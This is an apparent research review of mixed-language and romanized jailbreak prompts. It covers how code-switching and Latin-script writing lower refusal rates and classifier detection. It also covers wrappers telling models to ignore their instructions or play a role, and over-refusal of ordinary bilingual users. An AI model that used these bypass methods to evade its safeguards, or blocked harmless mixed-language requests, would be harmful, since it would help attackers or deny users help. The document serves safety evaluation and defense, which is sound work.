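# Mixed-Language Jailbreak Prompts as Safety Training Data

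## Mixed-language prompts and how safety training data are made

A mixed-language prompt is a request to a language model that contains more than one language or script. Bilingual people write this way to friends and to chatbots. Attackers do it too, because a model that declines a harmful request in English sometimes answers the same request when it mixes languages or scripts. Such an attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold.

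Developers defend against jailbreaks in two ways. Refusal training fine-tunes the main model (continues its training on a small set of chosen examples) to decline harmful requests. A separate model, called a prompt classifier or guard model, labels each prompt safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Both models learn from examples, and developers often get non-English examples by translating whole English prompts into one language at a time. Data made this way contains no mixed-language prompts.

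### Six ways to write one request

Here is how a speaker of Hindi and English might ask a chatbot about renewing a passport.

| Form | The request | Language | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | How do I renew my passport? | English | Latin |
| Hindi in its own script | मैं अपने पासपोर्ट का नवीनीकरण कैसे करूँ? | Hindi | Devanagari |
| Romanized Hindi | Main apne passport ka navinikaran kaise karun? | Hindi | Latin |
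| Mixed within a sentence | Main apna passport kaise renew karun? | Hindi and English | Latin |
| Mixed between sentences | I need to renew my passport. Yeh kaise karun? | English, then Hindi | Latin |
| Mixed in script | मैं अपने पासपोर्ट का navinikaran kaise karun? | Hindi | Devanagari and Latin |

Language and script vary separately here. The last line of the table is entirely in Hindi but changes alphabet halfway. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats language and script as separate dimensions when it sorts attacks on multilingual models. Real text often mixes both. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025), a large collection of Hindi-English sentences, gives an example that begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" (I have to go to the office tomorrow) and goes on in English with a complaint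 about the traffic. The English words "office" and "traffic" are written in Devanagari, and several of the Hindi words in Latin letters.

Romanized text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. The Hindi greeting "aap kaise hain" (how are you?) looks a little like English to a program that checks only the alphabet, but its vocabulary and grammar are entirely Hindi, as Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Gap*. Romanized Hindi also has no standard spelling. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) quote a user's message to an Indian health service: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", a question about what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The writer drops vowels and spells the word for "what" as both "kya" and "ky".

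Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one text, either within or between sentences. Some linguists use "code-switching" only for changes between sentences and call changes within a sentence "code-mixing". But Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

When the change comes inside a sentence, one language usually supplies the grammar. Linguists call it the matrix language, and they call the language that contributes words the embedded language. In "Main apna passport kaise renew karun?" the matrix language is Hindi. The verb comes last, as Hindi requires, and the ending of "karun" marks the speaker as "I". English is the embedded language and contributes "renew". ("Passport" hardly counts, since Hindi borrowed the word long ago.) With the roles reversed, the sentence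 might be "How do I renew my purana passport?", where "purana" is Hindi for "old". People find the distinction easy to apply. When three annotators marked the matrix language of 25,772 sentences for COMI-LINGUA, their agreement reached 0.976 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Speakers do not switch languages at random points. Gupta and colleagues cite a rule against switching between the root of a word and an ending that cannot stand alone. The passport sentence follows this rule because "renew" takes no Hindi ending. The Hindi verb for "do" comes after it and carries the ending instead. Habits still differ between communities. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), an experiment in which bilingual people talked with a code-switching chatbot, adds that a switch that sounds natural to some users may be totally unacceptable to others. Anyone generating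 mixed-language text therefore has to choose which speakers' habits to imitate.

### Who writes this way

Sheth and colleagues, citing the psycholinguist François Grosjean, report that more than half of the world's people speak two or more languages. This figure indicates how many people could mix languages but doesn't measure how often they do, and existing counts of that come from particular groups.

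The largest concerns romanization. Khullar and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages from an Indian nonprofit's WhatsApp service on pregnancy and newborn care. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were in Latin letters, which is 82% (the text of the paper gives 83%). The share was 73% for Telugu, 45% for Kannada, 41% for Nepali and 39% for Marathi. So, at least on phones, romanized writing is the norm for some languages and a large minority habit for others. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread of romanized writing, and of romanized mixing with English, to character limits, the habit of typing by sound, and convenience.

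The evidence on switching between languages comes from smaller samples. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied multilingual participants in two conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about culture. Among the 24 people who talked with a Llama model, 54% switched language at least once in the university conversation and 42% in the culture one. Among the 18 who talked with a GPT model, the shares were 28% and 67%. In a group of 18, one person changes the result by more than five percentage points, so these figures show that switching is ordinary behaviour but give only a rough idea of how often it happens.

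Chatbot logs show how people mix languages when no researcher is watching. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 Korean-English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of such logs, and found two recurring patterns. Some users embed words of one language in a sentence of the other. Others paste a passage in one language and give the instruction in the second, such as asking in Korean whether an AI wrote an English paragraph. Only 45 of the 335 conversations (about 13%) stated which language the answer should be in, and the rest left it to context. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, which presents a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture, lists Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English) alongside Hindi and English and gives the prevalence of code-switching as the reason.

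This matters for safety because people with very different aims send a model the same form of writing. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an unintentional scenario, in which someone writes in their own language and happens to get past the safeguards, from an intentional one, in which an attacker uses language deliberately to get past them. A filter that blocked every mixed-language prompt would stop both the attacker and the person with the passport.

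### From a red-team finding to training data

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model, usually on behalf of its developer, to find failures before others do. A finding at first consists of a harmful prompt and the unsafe answer it drew. To train refusals, the developer replaces that answer with a refusal. To train a prompt classifier, the developer labels the prompt alone "unsafe". The dataset also includes harmless requests, paired with useful answers for refusal training or labeled "safe" for a classifier. Deng and colleagues include them so that the model does not overfit to the safety examples, which in practice would mean refusing requests it should answer.

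Dataset builders enlarge the collection by translating each whole prompt into other languages, such as Hindi. They keep the original label because they assume a harmful request stays harmful when only the language changes. The resulting single-language translation data covers many languages, but each prompt is in only one. Translation is faster and cheaper than writing new attacks in each language, which requires people who speak it. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) observe in *BanglaShield* that training data for guard models often cover low-resource languages (those with little text online) only through machine translation.

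Self-Defence, a training method that Deng and colleagues propose, is a small-scale example of how safety training data are made and used. Their experiment starts with 50 English pairs of prompt and answer, with three unsafe prompts for every seven ordinary ones. The model translates each pair into nine other languages, and the researchers then fine-tune it on all 500 pairs, including the English originals.

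The same group built the best-known example of whole-prompt translation by hand. MultiJail contains 315 harmful prompts in English, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming dataset that the AI company Anthropic published. The Anthropic material consists of dialogues, so Deng and colleagues kept the first sentence of each. Native speakers then translated all 315 into nine languages, which the researchers chose by each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that supplies much of the text models learn from:

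- Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, with more than 1% each
- Arabic, Korean and Thai, with between 0.1% and 1%
- Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with less than 0.1%

A second group of native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. The set has 3,150 prompts, including those in English.

Deng and colleagues made MultiJail for testing, but Kabir and colleagues later put its Bengali prompts into a larger labelled corpus and trained a classifier on about 70% of that corpus. They also added romanized and mixed versions of every prompt, which whole-prompt translation does not produce. For example, translating the English passport request gives the Devanagari line of the table, but the other four lines would be in the data only if someone deliberately made them.

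### Measuring whether a safeguard works

The attack success rate, which Deng and colleagues call the unsafe rate, is the share of harmful test prompts that receive an unsafe answer. Because test sets run to thousands of prompts, researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. Deng and colleagues translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 judge them. On a preliminary set, its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators (0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance).

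In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) also score answers for refusal and comprehension. The refusal rate is the share of answers that contain any refusal phrase. Comprehension is the share of answers relevant to what the user asked. An answer fails on comprehension if it is random, is based on a misreading of the prompt, or merely repeats the prompt or comments on its languages.

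Refusal and attack success rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can count as both or as neither. To take a harmless example, suppose a developer has forbidden its model to help with passports, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't help with passport renewals. You fill in the form, attach two photographs and pay the fee." This counts as a refusal because it contains an apology, and as a successful attack because it contains the forbidden instructions. Yoo and colleagues found both in 19.7% of the answers from one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. A reply consisting only of "I see you are mixing Hindi and English" counts as neither, and it fails on comprehension. A model that often answers like this will have a low attack success rate because it cannot follow the prompts, and the rate may rise as the model's Hindi improves.

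Classifiers produce labels rather than answers, so they need their own measures. The unsafe-as-safe rate is the share of unsafe prompts that a classifier labels safe. If a test contains 200 unsafe prompts and the classifier labels 60 of them safe, the rate is 30%. A classifier that labeled every prompt unsafe would have a rate of zero, so researchers also report a measure that covers every class.

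Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For each class, precision is the share of the prompts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the prompts in the class that the classifier finds. If 900 of 1,000 prompts are safe, a classifier that labels all 1,000 safe has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is about 0.95 on the safe class and 0 on the unsafe class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. With more than two classes, a low macro-F1 doesn't always mean that the classifier labels unsafe prompts as safe. Kabir and colleagues grade prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe, and a classifier that labeled every severe prompt as harmful would lose much of its macro-F1 without labeling any of them safe.

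Safeguards can also err by declining or blocking harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Researchers measure it on harmless prompts, sometimes with dedicated test sets such as XSTest, which checks for exaggerated refusals in English. For mixed-language safeguards, over-refusal deserves as much attention as attack success. If every mixed-language prompt in a training set is labeled "unsafe", a classifier can score well by detecting the mixture and ignoring the request, and it will then block "Main apna passport kaise renew karun?" ("How do I renew my passport?"). Dan and colleagues raise a related worry about safety methods that suppress legitimate dialect.

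A model that refuses a harmful request in both English and Hindi may well refuse it in a sentence that mixes the two. If so, translated safety data are enough and mixed-language data are unnecessary. But the model may instead have learned to recognise harmful requests only in the forms that appeared in its training data. Do safety data made by translating attacks into one language at a time leave models vulnerable to mixed-language prompts? If so, does adding synthetic mixed-language data fix this without blocking people who mix languages every day?

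## How often mixed-language prompts get unsafe answers

Researchers have mostly found that mixed-language prompts get unsafe answers more often than the same requests in English, with increases ranging from a few percentage points to almost sixty. But models also give more unsafe answers in many single languages other than English, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. To measure that effect, researchers have to test the same request in English, in one other language, and in a mixture. Two groups have done this with written prompts, and mixing made only a small difference on average. One group found in 2024 that it raised the attack success rate by about four points over a single low-resource language, while the other found in 2026 that it lowered the rate by about two and a half points.

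### Mixing compared with one other language

For the 2024 experiment, Yoo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to combine the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail prompts into a single prompt. The resulting prompts contain 7.8 languages on average, far more than people mix in conversation. English makes up about 21% of the text, and each of the other languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%.

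The researchers sent these prompts to ten models, along with the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean and Javanese. The comparison is still informative, though the models and their rates are now out of date. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the six models with complete printed results. The last row is a plain average of the six.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
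|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 21.8 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| Average | 14.2 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

Mixed prompts succeed about twice as often as English ones, a rise of 16 points. Translating the prompts into Javanese alone accounts for almost 12 of those points, and mixing languages adds the other four. With 315 prompts, chance could move any one of these rates by about five points in either direction, so the gap between Javanese and mixed prompts on a single model is weak evidence. The gap is in the same direction on five of the six models, which is stronger evidence. Javanese is only one of MultiJail's three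 low-resource languages, and Bengali or Swahili might have given a different baseline.

Yoo and colleagues also tried prompts that change language only between sentences, with the harmful request among unrelated questions. These prompts got unsafe answers 28.0% of the time on average, which falls between the rates for Javanese and the full mixture.

The abstract reports "46.7% more attacks" than in English, but the six rows give an increase of 114%. The English average is 46.7% of the mixed average, so the abstract's figure may be this ratio misdescribed as an increase, though the paper doesn't show the calculation. The appendix adds printed results for only two more models, both from the Claude 3 family, and the other four of the ten appear only in a chart.

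Claude 3 Sonnet is an exception in the table, giving unsafe answers to 13.4% of the Korean prompts but only 3.2% of the mixed ones. Claude 3 Opus has the same pattern (7.8% and 3.2%), while the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did worst in Javanese, at 11.3% against 9.0% for mixed prompts. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained these models on the prompts, since most of MultiJail comes from a dataset that Anthropic published. This would explain the low rates overall, but it doesn't explain as well why Korean prompts got more unsafe answers than mixed ones.

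Some of the extra four points for mixed prompts may come from better comprehension, since a model that understands more of a harmful request is better able to carry it out. Averaged over the six models, 74% of answers to mixed prompts were relevant to the request, against 63% for Javanese. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the largest rise over Javanese (10.5 points) but understood the mixed prompts slightly less well than the Javanese ones.

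With mixed-language prompts, refusals fell much more than unsafe answers rose. The share of answers containing a refusal phrase dropped from 97% for English prompts to 54% for mixed ones. Since 30% of the answers to mixed prompts were unsafe, at least 15% were neither refusals nor unsafe. Many of the prompts that were no longer refused therefore got useless replies rather than harmful ones.

The effect also depends on the kind of harm. Yoo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered prompts about bias unsafely 2.0% of the time in English, 3.9% in Javanese and 17.1% in the mixture. For violent crime the rates were 18.5%, 25.1% and 32.1%. For this model, mixing therefore mattered most in a category where unsafe answers were rare in every individual language.

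### More languages, and rarer ones

Yoo and colleagues tested how the number of languages in a prompt affects attack success. They generated 160,965 prompts from all 511 possible sets of two, four, six, eight or ten of the MultiJail languages, and tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Attack success rose with the number of languages and was highest with all ten, but even mixtures of two, the number combined in Hinglish, succeeded more often than prompts in one language.

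This experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the number of languages, because larger sets are more likely to include a low-resource language. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 include one, while every set of eight does. A second analysis fixed the number at six and varied how rare the languages were. English counted as 0, a high-resource language as 1, a medium-resource one as 2 and a low-resource one as 3. The possible totals run from 7 (English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean) to 15. Attack success rose with the total, so rarity matters even when the number of languages stays the same.

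In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested spoken prompts that mix two widely used languages. They translated JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts, into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then mixed the five languages in pairs by replacing 40% to 60% of the words. When English was in the pair, the other language supplied the grammar. Native speakers checked the mixed prompts, a speech synthesizer read them aloud, and nine models that accept audio answered them.

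The average attack success rate was 16.4% for prompts in one language, 17.0% for prompts mixing English with another language, and 20.9% for prompts mixing two languages other than English. Adding English to another language barely changed the average rate, and it lowered the rate on three of the nine models. For the audio version of GPT-4o, the rate was 6.8% with one language, 7.8% with mixtures that included English, and 16.8% with mixtures that did not.

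The larger figure may overstate the effect of mixing languages, because the one-language average includes English, which usually has the lowest rate. If no English prompt had succeeded, the average for the other four languages would be 20.5%, just below the 20.9% for their mixtures. If English's rate was no higher than average, combining two non-English languages added between 0.4 and 4.5 points. A direct comparison, such as German alone and Italian alone against German mixed with Italian, would narrow this range.

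SALMoNN was the only model whose rate of unsafe answers fell, from 24.8% for prompts in one language to 10.7% for prompts mixing two non-English languages. It was also very poor at transcribing ordinary speech, averaging a score under 4%, so its low rate probably has little to do with safety. Without SALMoNN, the average rates are 15.3% for one language, 16.7% for mixtures with English and 22.2% for mixtures without English.

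The harmless half of the set shows how much mixing languages impairs the models' understanding. When the prompt mixed two non-English languages, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and the share of off-target replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Poor understanding alone should reduce the number of harmful answers, since a model cannot give instructions for a request it has misread, but the rate of harmful answers rose. Ceccatelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the failure lies in the safeguards and not in comprehension. The harmless results also show that ordinary users get fewer useful answers when they mix languages.

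### The study with the largest effect

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, report far larger increases. They gave three small open models (ones anyone can download) questions in English and in mixed form. In the mixed form, the matrix language is one of ten, including Arabic, German and Hindi, and provides about 60% of the content, while English is the embedded language. The questions include a general set of 814 on topics that most cultures regard as harmful, such as extremism, and a local set of about 300 on sensitivities specific to one culture, such as caste.

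| Model | General set, English | General set, mixed | Local set, English | Local set, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

In their text, Banerjee and colleagues give the average increases on the general set as 56.17% for Mistral and 22.57% for Llama. These must be percentage points, because the table shows gaps of 53.8 and 21.2 points, which would be relative increases of 295% and 76%. The text and table also disagree slightly about phi-4B, which goes from 9.46% to 69.08% in the text and from 9.19% to 67.58% in the table. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result much. Oddly, every English rate on the general set works out as a whole number of answers out of 74, while most of the mixed rates do not, so the two columns may be based on different numbers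 of answers.

Small models are only part of the explanation. Yoo and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and its English rate was almost the same, at 18.1%. Their ten-language mixtures raised that rate to 43.2%. Banerjee and colleagues reached 72.1% with only two languages, which suggests that something else in the design matters.

One possible explanation is that Banerjee and colleagues compare mixed questions only with English ones, never with the same question entirely in Hindi or Arabic. The increase therefore combines the effect of mixing languages with the effect of using any language other than English. In the 2024 experiment, using a single low-resource language produced nearly three-quarters of the rise over English.

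The questions and the scoring differ too. Many of the questions assume something insulting about a group and ask the model to elaborate. A mild equivalent would be "Why do people from the next town drive so badly?" A model that accepts the premise has already insulted the town. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted them as harmful if they violated norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality. This threshold is much lower than requiring instructions for a crime, so an answer can count as harmful without giving an attacker any practical help.

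The language of the answers may also matter, since the models answered mixed questions in mixed language. In a follow-up experiment on Mistral, Banerjee and colleagues translated between one and five fairly neutral words of an English question and asked for a mixed answer. The attack success rate was 64% to 65%, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions and 18% for English questions with English answers. Either translating a few words caused most of the increase over English, or asking for a mixed answer caused much of it. The researchers did not test unchanged English questions with mixed answers, which would separate the two explanations.

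Some evidence suggests that the answer format alone doesn't explain the unsafe answers. When the researchers translated the most toxic words instead, still with mixed-language answers, the rates were much lower. For Bengali, the rate was 28% with one such word translated and 18% with two, compared with 64% for fully mixed questions. But the model may have misread the translated words.

The increases in Banerjee and colleagues' table don't consistently grow with a language's distance from English, though they also write that distant languages had some of the most dramatic changes. On phi-4B, the largest increase was for German, a close relative of English, from 8% to 84%. On Llama, the increase was about 10 points for Arabic and 47 for Russian. I would be cautious about using any of these numbers to measure the gap that translated safety data leave open, but they do show that small models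 can behave much worse in a mixed-language conversation than in an English one.

### Newer models and African languages

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and included the single-language comparison that the 2025 experiment lacks. People in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful prompts in English about local situations. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of these prompts into seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá, and adapted names and places. For the mixed versions, a language model combined each translation with English, following three examples by a fluent bilingual speaker, and annotators corrected the output. These mixed prompts are much closer to everyday writing than a sentence in eight languages.

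The attack success rates below are averages over the seven languages, for the six models in the main comparison.

| Model | English | African language alone | Mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 26.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 19.8% | 18.9% |
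| Average | 20.2% | 19.5% | 17.0% |

Overall, mixed prompts succeeded less often than prompts in the African language alone on every model. Mixing did raise the success rate for particular languages, for example by about five points in both Hausa and Yorùbá with DeepSeek 3.2. The paper describes the mixed set as excluding isiXhosa but prints results for it. Without isiXhosa, the average gap narrows from 2.5 points to 2.0, and the order reverses for DeepSeek 3.2, with success rates of 18.5% for the African language alone and 19.2% for mixed prompts.

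Better safety training in newer models can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-4o appears in both experiments. In 2024, its rate of unsafe answers was five points higher for the mixture than for Javanese. In TukaBench, it was two points lower for the mixture than for the African languages. The different mixtures may be part of the reason, since each one in TukaBench combines English with a single other language. The results for spoken prompts are consistent with this, since mixing with English had little effect and mixing two other languages had more.

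GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as jailbroken, refused or deflected. "Deflected" means that the tested model neither complied nor refused, and usually had not understood the request. When the prompts changed from the African language to the mixture, Claude Haiku 4.5's deflections fell from 29% to 14% and its refusals rose from 41% to 64%. The attack success rate alone would not show most of this change. The English words apparently helped the model understand the requests, and it refused more often when it understood them.

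The comparison with English is less reliable. While building the set, Akinode and colleagues removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which probably raises the English rates. On the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, which did not go through that filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2% in English and an average of 32% in the seven African languages. DeepSeek 3.2 went from 0% to 19%, and GPT-5.2 only from 1% to 3%. Akinode and colleagues made no mixed versions of those prompts. So TukaBench is good evidence that adding English to an African language doesn't increase unsafe answers on average, but it can't establish that mixed prompts are as safe as English ones.

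### Who writes the prompts and who judges the answers

Differences of two to five points are small enough for the measurement method to matter. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4o wrote the mixed prompts, judged all the answers and was one of the models tested. It may have understood its own prompts unusually well or scored its own answers too leniently. Its rate of 26.0% does not stand out from the others, but either bias could still be present. One of the researchers checked 120 answers by hand and reported a correlation of 90.4% with GPT-4o's scores for attack success.

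Judge models tend to do worse on less familiar languages. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators on 92% of answers to prompts mixing English with another language, but on only 77% for prompts mixing German with Italian. The annotators also agreed with each other less often on the German-Italian prompts. Most disagreements between GPT-4.1 and the annotators were about whether an answer was jailbroken or deflected, and they almost never disagreed about whether it was a refusal or a jailbreak. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 matched the majority of three native speakers on 65% of answers overall, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. If the judge makes similar mistakes on single-language and mixed prompts, the errors may largely cancel out in a comparison of the two, but different mistakes could easily produce a gap of two or three points.

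The wording of the prompts also matters. Yoo and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o's translations instead of MultiJail's human ones. The average attack success rate over the six models fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, although comprehension improved from 74% to 85%. They suggest that the human translators used slang and indirect expressions, while GPT-4o's translations used formal, direct words that models recognise more easily. The drop of about four points is as large as the difference between Javanese and the mixture. A developer who tests only with machine-made mixtures could therefore underestimate the risk.

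In all of these experiments, the mixed text came from a language model or followed a fixed procedure, even where people corrected the result. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead had people write prompts for text-to-image models. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian regions of Karnataka and Punjab. Students attended workshops on AI safety and then looked for prompts that seemed innocent but produced harmful images. The researchers encouraged them to draw on their surroundings and the language they preferred to speak. For each prompt, a student saw 12 images from several models and could submit a harmful one and explain the harm.

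The collection has 26,139 prompt-image pairs from 524 people, including a large set of prompts that mix local languages with English. These prompts should be closer to real speech than those GPT-4o assembles from parallel translations, though the students who wrote them were looking for failures, unlike ordinary users. The students also noticed harms that an outside judge might miss. During the preparatory sessions, some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye, made from a prompt in Pidgin, because people there associate cats with witchcraft.

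PLACES cannot be compared directly with the other experiments on attack success rates, because its models produce images and it contains only failures that students chose to submit. Calculating how often mixed prompts fail would also require the prompts that students tried but did not submit.

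## Romanized text: why studies disagree on its effect

None of these experiments isolated the effect of writing a language in Latin letters, which is how most of the Hindi messages in the WhatsApp sample were typed. Two papers from 2026 did, with opposite results. Kabir and colleagues found that six language models labelled 47.0% of unsafe Bangla prompts as safe when they were written in Bangla script and 63.4% when they were romanized. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 South Asian languages and found that jailbreak success fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in romanized text.

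The two papers disagree mostly because they count different things. Nearly all the "jailbreaks" in IndicJR are harmless tasks, so a lower score on it doesn't show that a model is safer. Kabir and colleagues measured answers to harmful prompts and found that romanization made four of the six models comply more often. The other two complied less, apparently because they no longer understood the text.

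### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources. Five are safety datasets, including MultiJail. The sixth is a set of negative product reviews, which they turned into customer-support requests to supply safe examples. They used fixed rules to convert each dataset's categories into four grades: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. Offensive prompts are insulting but don't ask for harmful help. Harmful prompts ask for help with lower-risk harms, and severe prompts ask for help with higher-risk ones.

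Each prompt comes in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in a mixed form in which English, Hindi or Urdu words replace about 40% of the original words. The test set includes all three forms of its 2,049 prompts, 1,351 of which are unsafe. The table shows the unsafe-as-safe rate, the percentage of unsafe prompts classified as safe, for six general language models and three guard models.

| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
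|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| TigerLLM (9B) | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| Average of the six | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

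For the six language models, mixing adds two points on average and romanization adds 16. The small effect of mixing fits the earlier comparisons with a single language. But the mixed prompts here keep the remaining Bangla words in Bangla script, unlike "Main apna passport kaise renew karun?", which is entirely in Latin letters. The test doesn't include romanized Bangla with English words in it, which is probably a more common way to type.

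Some of these errors matter less than others, since an offensive prompt labelled safe may still deserve an answer. But the six models together also labelled 34.1% of severe prompts in Bangla script as safe. When the prompts were romanized, the models correctly identified only about half as many severe ones. TigerLLM, built specifically for Bangla, never used the "severe" label for prompts in any form.

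IndicGuard's results are direct evidence on whether single-language safety data is enough. Its training data covers Bangla but contains no romanized or mixed prompts. It does about as well on mixed prompts as on ordinary Bangla, but misses twice as many unsafe prompts when they are romanized. PolyGuard, whose 17 languages don't include Bangla, shows almost the same pattern.

Llama Guard 3 is worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones in romanized text than in Bangla script. In Bangla script it flags 43% of unsafe prompts and 1.0% of safe ones, a gap of 42 points. In romanized text it flags 48% and 19.8%, a gap of 28 points. It seems to improve with romanization if only its unsafe-as-safe rate is considered, since that rate falls by 5.5 points, but it also flags many more safe prompts.

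Kabir and colleagues also calculated how well each guard would work as a filter in front of the six language models. Without a filter, the models complied with an average of 35.8% of harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script and 34.0% in romanized form. IndicGuard would cut these rates to 16.5% and 22.6%, and PolyGuard to 19.6% and 22.5%. Both would still help with romanized text, but less than with Bangla script. In Bangla script, they would also block more than 60% of the merely offensive prompts. If each model filtered prompts using its own labels, compliance would fall by only about five percentage points in any form.

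A language model produced the romanized text behind these results, and nobody checked it by hand. It may be more regular than what people type, or contain errors that make a prompt harder to understand. The safe prompts are also unusually easy to classify, because 576 of the 698 in the test set are customer complaints built from templates. Low false alarm rates on them are weak evidence of how a classifier would treat a sensitive but legitimate question.

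### What counts as a jailbreak in IndicJR

About 88% of the 45,216 prompts in IndicJR consist of a harmless Wikipedia passage inside an adversarial wrapper. The wrapper tells the model to ignore its instructions, play a role, translate before doing the task, or answer in a particular format. In the main part of the test, the model must reply in JSON with a decision (refuse, comply or abstain) and a short justification. "Comply" counts as a successful jailbreak, and a reply that breaks the format counts as "abstain".

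In one of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's scoring examples, a passage in Odia says that a door helps close an entrance and protects the house, and the wrapper demands an answer in another format. The model replies "comply" and explains that the text gives geographical and population details. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri count this as a successful jailbreak, although the passage is harmless and the explanation is unrelated to it.

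The comparison of scripts uses only these wrapped harmless tasks. Success fell to 41.6% for romanized text and to 48.8% for "mixed" text, which in the paper means lines in native script alternating with romanized lines of the same language. Because only the script changes, the 48.8% figure is not evidence about Hinglish.

Differences in language and model choice don't explain the conflict with the Bangla results. IndicJR includes Bangla, under the name Bengali, and jailbreak success in that language fell from 76.7% to 41.0% with romanization. Both papers also tested Llama 4 Maverick. With romanization, the success rate of jailbreaks against it fell by 33 points in IndicJR, while its compliance with harmful Bangla prompts rose by about four points in the other paper.

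Most refusals in the main test seem to come from the required JSON format, and it's difficult to credit them to a safeguard that recognised an attack. In control prompts that gave the same kind of harmless task without a wrapper, the 12 models still refused about half the tasks on average when JSON was required, ranging from 4% for Grok-4 to 92% for Ministral. Without the required format, nine models refused none. With neither the format nor any reason to refuse, the models also carried out between 93% and 100% of the wrapped tasks. A model that refuses a harmless wrapped task has arguably resisted manipulation, since the wrapper tells it to ignore the rules, but the control results make this reading hard to sustain.

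There is some evidence of misunderstanding. In a manual review, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found refusals that wrongly claimed the user had supplied no text, including one in Gujarati. A model that can't make sense of a romanized passage might well respond this way. But they don't report how many of these refusals came from romanized prompts, or separate refusals from abstentions by script, so the fall could reflect misreading, extra caution, or both.

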